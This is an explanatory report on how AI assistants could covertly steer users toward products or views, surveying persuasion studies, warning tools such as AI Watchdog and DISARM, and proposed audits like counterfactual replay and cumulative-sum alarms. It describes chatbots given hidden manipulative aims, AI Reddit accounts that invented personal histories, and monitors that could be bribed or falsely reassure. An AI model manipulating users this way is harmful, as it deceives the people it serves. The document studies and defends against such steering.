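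The steering in this experiment was probably easier to notice than it would be for Ana. The assistant almost always argued against what the person already believed, and the co-writing experiment on social media found that people notice a slant more often when it opposes their views. Ana had no opinion of Norvel to contradict. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more suspicious. That suspicion should have raised ratings in the control group too, so it isn't clear whether it made the difference between the groups larger or smaller.

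The steering was also harder to notice because each person saw at most a few short passages, all relevant to the conversation. Grok's insertions in May 2025, by contrast, were off topic. Someone who asked about baseball and got claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa could see that something was wrong without remembering earlier answers or knowing anything about South Africa.

Grok's users could also prove it to others, which Ana could not do with a screenshot of her kettle recommendation. A screenshot of an answer to a sinus question that ends in South African politics is good evidence on its own. If ten million people had received such answers, only one in 100,000 would have needed to post one for the public to see 100 examples.

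### Shopping, health and money

The main obstacle in the covert experiment was that few conversations touched on a relevant subject. About 1.8% concerned economic problems and 4.5% concerned everyday money and work. Other political topics would have offered even fewer opportunities, since immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations and abortion for 0.04%.

An assistant that steers purchases can wait for the user to bring them up. When Ana asks which kettle to buy, it has to recommend something, and naming Norvel takes no more words than naming a competitor. If she has ten conversations a week and one in 50 is about a purchase, the assistant gets about ten opportunities a year, and each time she wants its opinion and is ready to spend money. The e-book experiment showed how much a chatbot can influence a choice under those conditions.

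Giving money advice also offers an AI assistant direct opportunities for manipulation. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their own household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. It barely changed their understanding of economic concepts, so they seem to have acted on the advice without becoming much better at judging it.

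The evidence on health is less direct. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. A patient may still have to see a doctor before acting on medical advice, and the doctor would give her a second opinion that Ana doesn't get when she buys a kettle.

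People don't always act on advice from a chatbot they trust. In *People prefer AI to human advice* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The AI in that study was trying to raise money, which may explain the difference.

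Shopping, health and money would therefore probably give a company many more chances to steer people than basic income did. It is unclear whether users would also notice more of the steering. They would be more attentive, but a product recommendation in answer to a question about products stands out less than an unexpected remark about government policy.

### What a month of use does to trust

People in the covert experiment trusted the assistant only mildly. Over the four weeks before the steering began, average trust rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. Ana, who let her assistant help with a tax form, would presumably score higher. The steering seemed to have a larger effect on people who trusted the assistant more (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 for the rest), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

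In another study, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 from the first day to the last. People also became more willing to follow its advice, but they didn't change their ratings of how appropriate its answers were.

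The researchers varied whether the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, a profile of the user, or neither. Closeness and perceived competence grew at about the same rate in all three groups, so repeated use seems to matter more than personalization. After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and some of the change may come from answering the same questions every day.

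*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes a longer trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 3,500 people used chatbots over a month. The researchers varied how strongly each chatbot tried to build a relationship with its user. People sought more companionship from AI even as they enjoyed it less, and they became most attached to chatbots that made a moderate effort to build a relationship. Gausen reported that emotional conversations improved mood at first but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

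If the same happens with ordinary assistants, people may keep consulting one they no longer particularly enjoy. That would weaken the market discipline Velez and colleagues hope for, in which users who sense a bias go elsewhere. Their participants said they were less willing to continue using the assistant, but none had used it for even six months. Neither of the other two studies involved secretly steering anyone towards a product or policy, so we can't tell from them whether growing closer to an assistant makes people worse at noticing such steering.

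### Is AI persuasion happening outside experiments?

Researchers disagree about how much laboratory results reveal about ordinary life. The laboratory evidence includes a study by Hackenburg and colleagues that covered 18,978 conversations and compared AI with canvassers and champion debaters. The AI Security Institute, which employs several of those researchers, has studied more than 80,000 people in total, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

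Tadepalli (2026) replies in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that this ability has had little visible effect on politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and still did worse than the polls predicted. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its tools, none of the five reached a substantial real audience.

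The election result is weak evidence, because Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The low reply rate is more informative, and it fits Simon's argument that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. That argument applies only partly to a daily assistant. Ana already opens hers several times a week, so the company has her attention, though perhaps not on the right subject, as the basic income experiment showed.

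Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, guesses that AI's overall ability to influence people falls between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. Linch notes that the donations in the Save the Children experiment were fractions of a pound. Linch also describes a covert test outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of human users, and some invented personal histories, such as being a rape victim. Forum users knew that others were trying to persuade them, but they didn't know that AI ran some of the accounts.

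People who are more worried expect the technology to improve. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders. If so, the small effect on views about basic income may quickly become outdated, although a better persuader would still need an opportunity to persuade.

Tadepalli deliberately leaves out cases in which an AI controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations, which are closer to Ana's. Such steering would produce no advertisements to count and no unanswered text messages, so we can learn little from its absence in the political evidence. The covert experiment is more useful here because the researchers knew whom they had tried to steer and could compare them with people they hadn't.

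## Warnings and tools that help users notice

Participants in the basic income experiment had to notice the steering without help. Other researchers have tested short warnings, training, and software that monitors a conversation. These aids might make people better at recognising steering, or they might only make people less likely to follow steered advice. They could also make people doubt all advice equally, in which case Ana would reject the Norvel oven but also ignore a good tip about her taxes.

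### A dog that barks at manipulation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, an animated dog that appears beside a chat window. A separate AI model checks each answer, and the dog barks if the model classifies it as manipulative. In their experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a presentation on social media. The researchers scripted 10 of the chatbot's 28 answers to include a manipulation, such as flattery, favouring a brand or claiming to have human memories. Participants could flag any answer they thought was manipulative.

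There were five groups of 30 people:

| Help participants received | Manipulative answers they flagged | Steered recommendations they followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| A briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| The briefing, plus writing a manipulative message themselves | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warnings they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warnings they had to answer in writing | 0.7% | 63.0% |

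Four-fifths of participants flagged none of the ten manipulations, and the differences in flagging between the groups weren't statistically significant. Only dismissible warnings reliably reduced how often people followed the chatbot. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than another nearby. Half of the people without help chose the praised hotel, compared with 13% of those who received these warnings.

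People who received the warnings may have seen no point in flagging an answer that a warning had already flagged. But they didn't report more manipulation when asked afterwards either. The warnings seem to have changed people's choices without making them more aware of the manipulation.

We can't calculate a d′ for the participants because the paper doesn't report how often they flagged the 18 ordinary answers. It also doesn't report whether the barking made them reject good recommendations, even though they made some choices after ordinary answers. General suspicion could therefore explain the drop in compliance.

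The dog's own d′ was about 1.8, much higher than the e-book shoppers'. On average it caught 8.7 of the 10 scripted manipulations and raised 4.4 false alarms on the 18 other answers. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of those other answers, so most of the false alarms were real mistakes.

Even so, most of the dog's barks would be false alarms if manipulation were rare. Suppose it monitored 1,000 of Ana's conversations, each with one answer, and 20 of the answers favoured Norvel. At the same error rates, it would bark at about 17 of those 20 and at about 240 honest answers, so only about one bark in 15 would be correct. Ana would probably start to ignore it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them, but their own study lasted only 30 to 40 minutes.

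### Showing people the hidden aim

DISARM, an interface by Smith and colleagues, warns users about possible manipulation and explains it. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. A small tag then marks each reply that uses a manipulative tactic. Users can open a tagged reply to see the phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

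The researchers tested DISARM on 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone towards risky decisions when they wanted help managing their money. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. People using DISARM also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, against 4.30).

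DISARM helped people notice and resist manipulation, but about 40% of its users' messages showed no resistance. Fewer than 5% of the messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and people were much more likely to dispute its arguments.

The tags were so informative because the chatbot recorded which tactic it planned to use, and why, before each reply, and DISARM displayed this plan. The experiment therefore shows what people do when they can see the chatbot's plan, which a company secretly steering its users wouldn't provide.

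Smith and colleagues also had an AI model identify the tactics from the text alone. Its agreement with human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49), while the coders in the AI Watchdog study reached 0.78 when judging whether an answer was manipulative. The manipulations in that study were probably more obvious. For example, the researchers told the chatbot to claim it remembered things like the smell of bread. A slight preference for Norvel would be harder to identify.

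We don't know how DISARM affects trust in honest answers, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. Both groups trusted AI assistants in general less by the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the manipulation to everyone. DISARM users lost more of their belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind. That could be a sign of general suspicion, but they had also just talked to an assistant that was manipulating them. The study tested only one session, so we don't know whether people would keep reading the tags after a month.

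### A paragraph of warning

A written warning is much cheaper than a monitoring tool. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a paragraph explaining that language models can have motives other than accuracy, can be prompted to manipulate people, and may present only one side of an issue.

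The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. That was about two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots hadn't moved opinions far to begin with. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this helped no more than the general warning. The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's own view, so most people could probably see its direction anyway. Ana would benefit more from knowing the direction, since she couldn't see it from a single kettle recommendation.

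Other warnings have failed, including the Cornell team's notices about biased autocomplete. The warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments may have been easier to apply because their chatbots argued openly, while autocomplete only suggests the end of a sentence. The content of a warning probably matters too, because readers can know that an AI wrote a message without knowing what the AI is trying to achieve. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested labels on policy messages with 1,601 Americans. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the messages shifted opinions by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, although most people believed the label.

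PsyPost describes an experiment in which people divided a public budget after talking to a politically biased chatbot. About half recognised the bias, but awareness alone didn't counter its effect. People who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

Orchinik and Rand's experiments don't show whether the warning improved people's sensitivity, because every chatbot was trying to persuade and the paper reports no measure of whether people noticed. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the warning protected people without making them distrust AI in general. But someone can report unchanged trust in AI and still discount whatever the chatbot says in the next ten minutes, including things that are true.

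### When suspicion blocks good advice

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested how suspicion affects truthful persuasion. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change their minds. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. Others read the same claim, saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party, and read about his donations or political statements.

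Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, about Altman, so the stronger warning made the correction 28% smaller. It also slightly reduced people's trust in chatbots. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

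Some resistance was reasonable, because ChatGPT had been instructed to persuade participants and they hadn't seen that instruction. But the warnings also made people less likely to accept arguments that were supposed to be truthful. If Ana read that her assistant's owner had donated to a party she dislikes, she might doubt the assistant's tax advice, but she would still have no reason to doubt its advice on kettles.

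The experiment also included a mild warning that AI systems may be biased, without saying in which direction, and it had almost no effect. An earlier version of the study, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, quotes this warning, which mentioned efforts to make AI balanced and called AI systems "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned motives and manipulation. The wording differs too much to conclude from the two results that a general warning blocks slanted persuasion but leaves truthful persuasion alone. Nobody has yet tried the same warning on both slanted and truthful chatbots.

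One training study did include an honest request. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had some of their 274 participants play a language model in training, predicting words and choosing the replies that would earn the highest reward. The rest watched a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means for no stated cause, and the third recommended hotels, giving priority to "Featured" ones.

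The training reduced the odds that a chatbot would succeed by 42%, which would lower a 50% chance to about 37%, though the result only just reached statistical significance. Success rates fell for all three chatbots, including the one raising money for charity, which suggests that the training made people somewhat more suspicious of chatbots in general. Among people who paid, however, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones ($71.81 on average, against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18, against $60.82). Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that people could tell the requests apart, but the evidence is weak because the averages leave out everyone who refused to pay.

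The hotel chatbot most resembles Ana's assistant, although it marked the hotels it promoted. People with training rated it more ethical than people without training did. Understanding how a model works may therefore make people more comfortable with a recommendation that serves somebody else.

### Learning that you can be fooled

People are unlikely to use a defence if they think they don't need one. In *Dispelling the illusion of invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) examined people's belief that deceptive advertising doesn't work on them. In three studies, they taught people to resist advertisements that misuse authority. An actor in a white coat praising a medicine would be a typical example, while a real doctor discussing it could be a legitimate use of authority.

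After the training, deceptive advertisements became less persuasive and legitimate ones became more persuasive. General suspicion should have made both less persuasive, so this is better evidence that people learned to tell the two apart than any of the chatbot studies provide. The resistance to deception also extended to new advertisements, lasted over time and appeared outside the laboratory. It was strongest when the researchers first showed people that they had been fooled themselves.

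In a similar lesson, an assistant might steer Ana towards a product and then reveal how it did so. That could make her take the risk seriously, but she would still need something to look for. While a viewer can ask whether the person in the white coat is a doctor, Ana can't tell from a kettle recommendation whether Norvel paid for it.

Research on misinformation is also cautiously encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a signal-detection analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which seeing weakened examples of misleading tactics helped people tell reliable content from unreliable without making them distrust everything. But they also cite five studies in which such training helped people recognise emotional manipulation, yet helped them judge what was true only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence concerns fixed material such as social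 media posts, whereas in a long conversation slanted answers are mixed with useful ones.

### Trusting the monitor

A monitoring tool has to be trustworthy too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their own tool as a second layer of persuasion. In their results, the dog changed people's choices without making them report more manipulation, which is what a company would want from covert steering. If a competitor of Norvel secretly paid the tool's maker, the dog could bark at every Norvel recommendation and ignore equally slanted praise for the competitor. Each warning would be accurate, but the tool would still be covertly steering Ana toward the competitor.

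The company behind the assistant is best placed to build an accurate monitor because it knows what instructions it gave the model, but it also has the most to lose from revealing them. Its monitor could warn Ana about flattery and emotional pressure but never mention Norvel, and she might take the lack of a warning as a sign that the kettle advice was impartial. Smith and colleagues describe a related risk, the "protective honeypot", a tool whose warnings reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative assistant. They suggest the tool should sometimes help people leave the conversation or switch to another assistant.

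An independent monitor would have less reason to protect the Norvel deal, but it would need to read everything Ana writes. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. A monitor with access to many users' conversations could also learn which users are easiest to influence. The researchers therefore call for independent audits of monitors and for software that runs on the user's own device. They hosted the model in their experiment themselves, but chose one that others can download and run. Running it on her own device would protect Ana's privacy, but the software would still have to infer the hidden aim from the text, which Smith and colleagues' classifier failed to do.

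## Measurable signs of covert steering

The classifier that Smith and colleagues tested had only the wording of a conversation to go on. Someone who worries about a human adviser looks at more than wording. A daughter might notice that her father's broker keeps recommending one firm's funds, never mentions a cheaper one, and has become the only person her father asks about money. Judges look for similar signs in undue influence cases. Researchers could measure a rough equivalent of each sign in an assistant:

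| Warning sign in a human adviser | Proposed measurement for an assistant | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The advice keeps benefiting someone for no clear reason | Tilt: extra recommendations of the beneficiary, compared with a reference assistant | The assistant's answers |
| The adviser never mentions obvious alternatives | Options left out: share of good alternatives missing from the answers | The assistant's answers |
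| The adviser finds faults only in rivals | One-sided evidence: how unevenly the assistant criticises and praises | The assistant's answers |
| The person's choices no longer resemble earlier ones | Drift: change in choices beyond that of matched users | Many people's purchases |
| The person stops asking anyone else | Outside checking: share of decisions for which the user consults another source | The user's behaviour |
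| The person is upset to learn of the arrangement | Endorsement after disclosure: share of people who keep their choice | The user's answers to questions |

All six are proposals. Researchers have tried versions of some on single conversations, but no study has validated any of them as a test for slow steering. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that most work on manipulative chatbots focuses on behaviour visible within one session.

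### Tilt towards a beneficiary

Tilt is the difference between how often an assistant recommends the beneficiary and how often an honest assistant would have done so for the same people. Nobody can observe the second figure directly, but an auditor could estimate it by counterfactual replay:

1. Collect real questions, such as Ana's about kettles, to which a Norvel product is a possible answer.
2. Send each question to her assistant and to a reference assistant, ideally the same model without the instructions or training that came with the Norvel deal.
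3. Repeat each question several times, because a model can answer the same question differently.
4. Subtract the reference assistant's share of Norvel recommendations from her assistant's.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) applied a version of this to a simulated travel agency. One language model, told that the agency earned commission, wrote sales messages, while a fixed template listed only the facts about the same trip. A second model played the traveller and rated each trip's fit, trustworthiness, risk and urgency, and a formula turned those ratings into a decision to accept or decline. Over 143 pairs, the sales messages got 7.7 more acceptances per 100 than the template. With a different model as the traveller, they got 3.5 more.

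No humans took part, so these aren't rates for real customers. Liu also chose borderline cases, where a message could most easily change the decision. The comparison was with a bare list of facts, so part of the gap may be ordinary enthusiasm that a chatbot without a commission would also show.

An auditor using a replay can mistake random variation for tilt. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions and found that a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Merely rewording a sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time. An auditor should therefore also reword the questions at random and measure how much the recommendations change. Random changes should push some answers towards Norvel and others away from it, so the net tilt is more reliable than the number of answers that differ.

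Replay works best on the first question in a conversation. If Ana's assistant recommends a Norvel kettle and she asks whether it comes in steel, her second message makes no sense in a replay where the reference assistant recommended something else.

The auditor must also know which beneficiary to test for. They could start with the companies that buy labelled advertisements in chatbots, but a secret partner like Norvel might not be among them.

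### Missing options and one-sided evidence

To measure what an assistant leaves out, an auditor could list the good options beforehand and count how many never appear in its answers. Short answers leave out most products, so it is more useful to compare how often the assistant omits Norvel's products with how often it omits equally good ones from rivals. If it omits the rivals' products twice as often, brevity can't explain the difference.

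A user can run a simpler check by asking for a comparison. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told twelve models to act as assistants on a travel site with sponsors. Each model had to choose between a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable one costing $500 to $700. The ten open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. Ana could ask about ovens with and without first requesting a table, and see whether the recommendation changes. But she would not catch an assistant that also left the cheaper oven out of the table.

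Maier and colleagues also show how easily such measurements go wrong. In another test, they counted how often a model brought up a sponsored flight without making clear that it was sponsored. Their first result was 3%, compared with about 96% in the study they were repeating. The AI judge had counted the word "sponsoring" in the model's private reasoning as disclosure to the user. After they corrected this, the rate for the open models was 72%.

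One-sided evidence is harder to assess because the facts may favour one side. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, avoided this problem by changing only what the user said. They first made six models pick a side on 220 contested questions, ranging from public policy to software design. Then, in fresh conversations, a user leaned one way or the other and asked for help thinking the question through. The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it opposed their own choice, but in 16% when it matched. In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position, the model didn't disclose that it had a view.

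They scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the model's own side. An auditor could use the same scale for replies about kettles. Suppose Ana's assistant scores +3 for Norvel when she says she is leaning towards Norvel, and +1 when she is leaning towards a rival. The average, (3 + 1)/2 = 2, measures the assistant's own bias towards Norvel. Half the difference, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, measures how much its replies shift towards the brand she favours. An assistant that only flattered her would score +3 and −3, which gives a bias of 0.

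Asking the assistant to argue for each kettle in turn wouldn't reveal a bias toward one of them. All six models argued for either side at nearly full strength when a user requested it, and favored one side only when giving advice. Nobody had paid for these preferences, which presumably came from training, so this method can't distinguish a commercial deal from a model's own preference.

### Changes in the user

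The other three measurements concern the user, and they are weaker evidence because people change for many reasons.

Drift is how much more the choices of people who use the assistant change than those of similar people who don't. Suppose both groups chose Norvel for 20% of their appliances last year, and this year users chose it for 32% and non-users for 24%. Norvel's share rose by 12 points among users and 4 among non-users, so the drift is 8 points. But people who chose this assistant may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. If non-users rely on other assistants that also favour Norvel, the comparison will understate the steering.

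Drift can also come from good advice. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) proposes separating changes of mind that follow new evidence from those caused by a model's repeated nudging. Its benchmark tests whether models track users' beliefs correctly, mostly in synthetic conversations, so it can't show whether anyone was steered. An auditor might apply the distinction by checking whether Norvel purchases rose only after a price cut or a favourable review. This check would miss an assistant that steers by passing on every good review of Norvel but no good reviews of its competitors.

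Outside checking is the share of decisions for which a person consults another source. A low share may be normal even among people whose assistant is honest. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 300 regular ChatGPT users, and 60% said they preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. An auditor can therefore use a fall in checking mainly to judge how much harm steering could do if it happened. It would be more suspicious if the assistant began to discourage second opinions, or stopped linking to independent reviews once the Norvel deal began.

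Endorsement after disclosure is the share of people who keep a choice once they know how and why the assistant influenced it. Salvi and colleagues came close to measuring this when they let e-book shoppers reconsider their choice between the book and the cash after the debriefing. The measure needs a control group because some people regret any purchase. If 82% of honestly advised buyers would keep their oven after seeing a full comparison, but only 70% of steered buyers would, the steering accounts for the difference of 12 percentage points.

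High endorsement wouldn't rule out steering by the assistant, because people readily defend choices they never made, and Ana may simply like her oven. Low endorsement can also mislead, because someone furious about the secret deal might return a good oven to punish the company.

### How much one recommendation reveals

Suppose a replay has shown that an honest assistant would recommend Norvel in 60% of appliance questions like Ana's, and that a steered one does so in 70%. A Norvel recommendation is then 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, times as likely from a steered assistant as from an honest one. A recommendation of a rival is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, times as likely. Taking logarithms lets us add up the evidence from separate recommendations:

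- Norvel: ln(0.7/0.6) = +0.1542
- a rival: ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.2877

If the assistant is steering, the average is (0.7 × 0.1542) − (0.3 × 0.2877) ≈ 0.0216 nats per recommendation. A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms.

An ideal observer would remember every recommendation and know both percentages. If she starts with a 1% suspicion that the assistant is steering, the odds against it are 99 to 1, so she needs ln 99 ≈ 4.60 nats of evidence to reach even odds. At 0.0216 nats per recommendation, that takes about 213 recommendations, or more than 21 years at Ana's rate of ten a year. Even after 213 recommendations from a steered assistant, chance would lead about a third of such observers to put the probability of steering below 5% or above 95%.

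Stronger steering is much easier to detect. If the assistant recommended Norvel 90% of the time, each recommendation would provide about 0.226 nats of evidence, and Ana would need only about 20 recommendations to detect the steering. Tripling the tilt from 10 points to 30 makes each recommendation about ten times as informative.

An auditor can pool recommendations from many users instead of waiting for more from one. With one recommendation from each of 1,000 people, honest advice would produce about 600 for Norvel and steered advice about 700. Chance typically moves such a count by only about 15, so the difference would be obvious to the auditor even though no single user could see it. But pooling works this well only if the assistant steers everyone. If it steers one user in ten, Norvel's overall share rises from 60% to just 61%, and the auditor needs about 22,000 recommendations to move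 from the same 1% initial suspicion to even odds that the assistant is steering.

### An alarm that keeps score

Ana's assistant was honest for eight months before it began to steer her, and that history would delay detection by a simple running total of the evidence. Each honest recommendation lowers the total by about 0.0226 nats on average. After 100 of them, the total would be about 2.3 nats below zero, and it would take about 105 steered recommendations to bring it back to zero.

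A cumulative-sum alarm, a method from industrial quality control, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + evidence from the latest recommendation)

Starting from zero, three Norvel recommendations in a row raise the score to 0.46. Recommending a rival then lowers it to 0.17, and a second rival recommendation returns it to zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 4.6, the alarm would sound after about 175 steered recommendations on average, and would sound falsely about once in 5,000 honest ones.

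That is still far too slow for Ana. An auditor who saw 1,000 recommendations a day could use a threshold of 10. Reaching it would take about 425 steered recommendations, or less than half a day, and false alarms would occur about once every three years.

The alarm would also sound if Norvel launched a better kettle and an honest assistant began to recommend it 70% of the time. The auditor would therefore have to keep rerunning the reference assistant and updating the 60% figure.

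*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a related test, which treats the audit as a series of bets that a model's behaviour has changed. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. If the behaviour hasn't changed, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the result every day and stop once the stake reaches 20, without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

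### Counting tactics or measuring their effect

An auditor without a reference assistant might count manipulative tactics instead. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) helps show how useful that count is. In the study, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them talked to Gemini 3 Pro when it had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to the same model when it had a covert goal but instructions not to deceive them. The rest read cards that also favoured one side.

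The researchers distinguish propensity (how often a model manipulates) from efficacy (how much it changes people's beliefs and actions). In the policy conversations, an AI judge looked for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions didn't differ reliably in how often they changed people's views on policy. In finance and health, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures but not most.

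People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group of people. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so a model counted as effective if it moved people more than slanted cards did.

Ana's assistant would probably score zero on propensity, because praising a kettle's real strengths isn't one of the eight tactics, but it could still persuade her to buy an oven.

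*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared the tactics used in everyday advice with their effects on people's beliefs. Its dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between 1,035 people and GPT-4o, which had a harmful hidden aim, a harmless one, or none. Before and after the conversation, people rated a related belief from 0 to 100, such as whether paid mental health tools work better than free ones. Scores from existing manipulation detectors were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. The best predictor was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.14.

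This result is weaker evidence against the detectors than it seems, because the researchers included conversations with no hidden aim and counted shifts in either direction. A detector scored worse for correctly ignoring honest advice that changed someone's mind by 30 points.

Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the initial rating. The predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, but the predictions were typically off by 20 to 22 points. Predicting the average shift for everybody would have done almost as well, since the shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points. For now, an auditor has to ask people about their beliefs before and after to know whether an assistant changed them.

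### "Steering" in real ChatGPT logs

Karnam and colleagues surveyed 300 people, who also donated their ChatGPT histories, about 825,000 exchanges in all. The researchers used GPT-4o to label who was steering each exchange. Users followed a suggestion from ChatGPT in 18.3% of exchanges, didn't follow one in 24.6%, and received none in the other 57.1%. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% before GPT-4o's release to almost 50% later.

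These figures don't measure covert steering. Karnam and colleagues use "steering" for any follow-up question or suggestion at the end of a reply, such as an offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list. The user can see the offer and refuse it, and researchers can't tell from the logs whether it has a hidden purpose. GPT-4o's labels were also correct for only 75% of a sample that people checked.

Users' habit of following suggestions could still help a company that wanted to steer them. After giving Ana a soup recipe, the assistant might offer to find her a blender, so it could recommend appliances more often than the ten times a year she asks about them. An auditor could count how often such offers lead to Norvel's products and compare the months before and after the deal. The extra recommendations would also give the auditor more evidence.

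### When Norvel really is the best

All six measurements can mislead if an assistant favours Norvel because Norvel makes the best kettles. It would recommend Norvel often, leave out worse kettles and criticise rivals more. Its users would drift towards Norvel and stop checking elsewhere because the advice was good. They would probably endorse their choices afterwards, but many people who had been steered might do the same.

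Replay handles this case best, because a well-informed reference assistant would recommend Norvel just as often. It fails if the reference assistant has the same unjustified preference. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) found a preference that several models share. It had four models rank five product pages and changed only the names on one of them. That page ranked 3.21 on average with its real brand and product names and 3.65 with invented ones (1 is the top). All four models favoured the real names, although no brand had paid for this. A replay that compared two of these models might miss the preference, but swapping the names reveals it in both.

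A better-known brand did no better than a lesser-known one when either name replaced the original, so the preference wasn't simply for fame. It also isn't clearly a mistake, because a buyer can reasonably prefer a company with a record of repairing its kettles to one that nobody has heard of.

An auditor could try to measure the preference in dollars, though this too is untested. The auditor would raise the price of Norvel's kettle in the product information the assistant sees until the assistant stopped recommending it, then do the same for a similar rival. If the assistant drops the rival once it costs $2 more than the alternatives, but keeps recommending Norvel's kettle until it costs $12 more, it is treating Norvel's name as worth about $10. Independent tests and repair records could then show whether Norvel's kettles are $10 better. If they aren't, the auditor has found an unjustified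 preference, though not necessarily a paid one.

### What tracking users costs them

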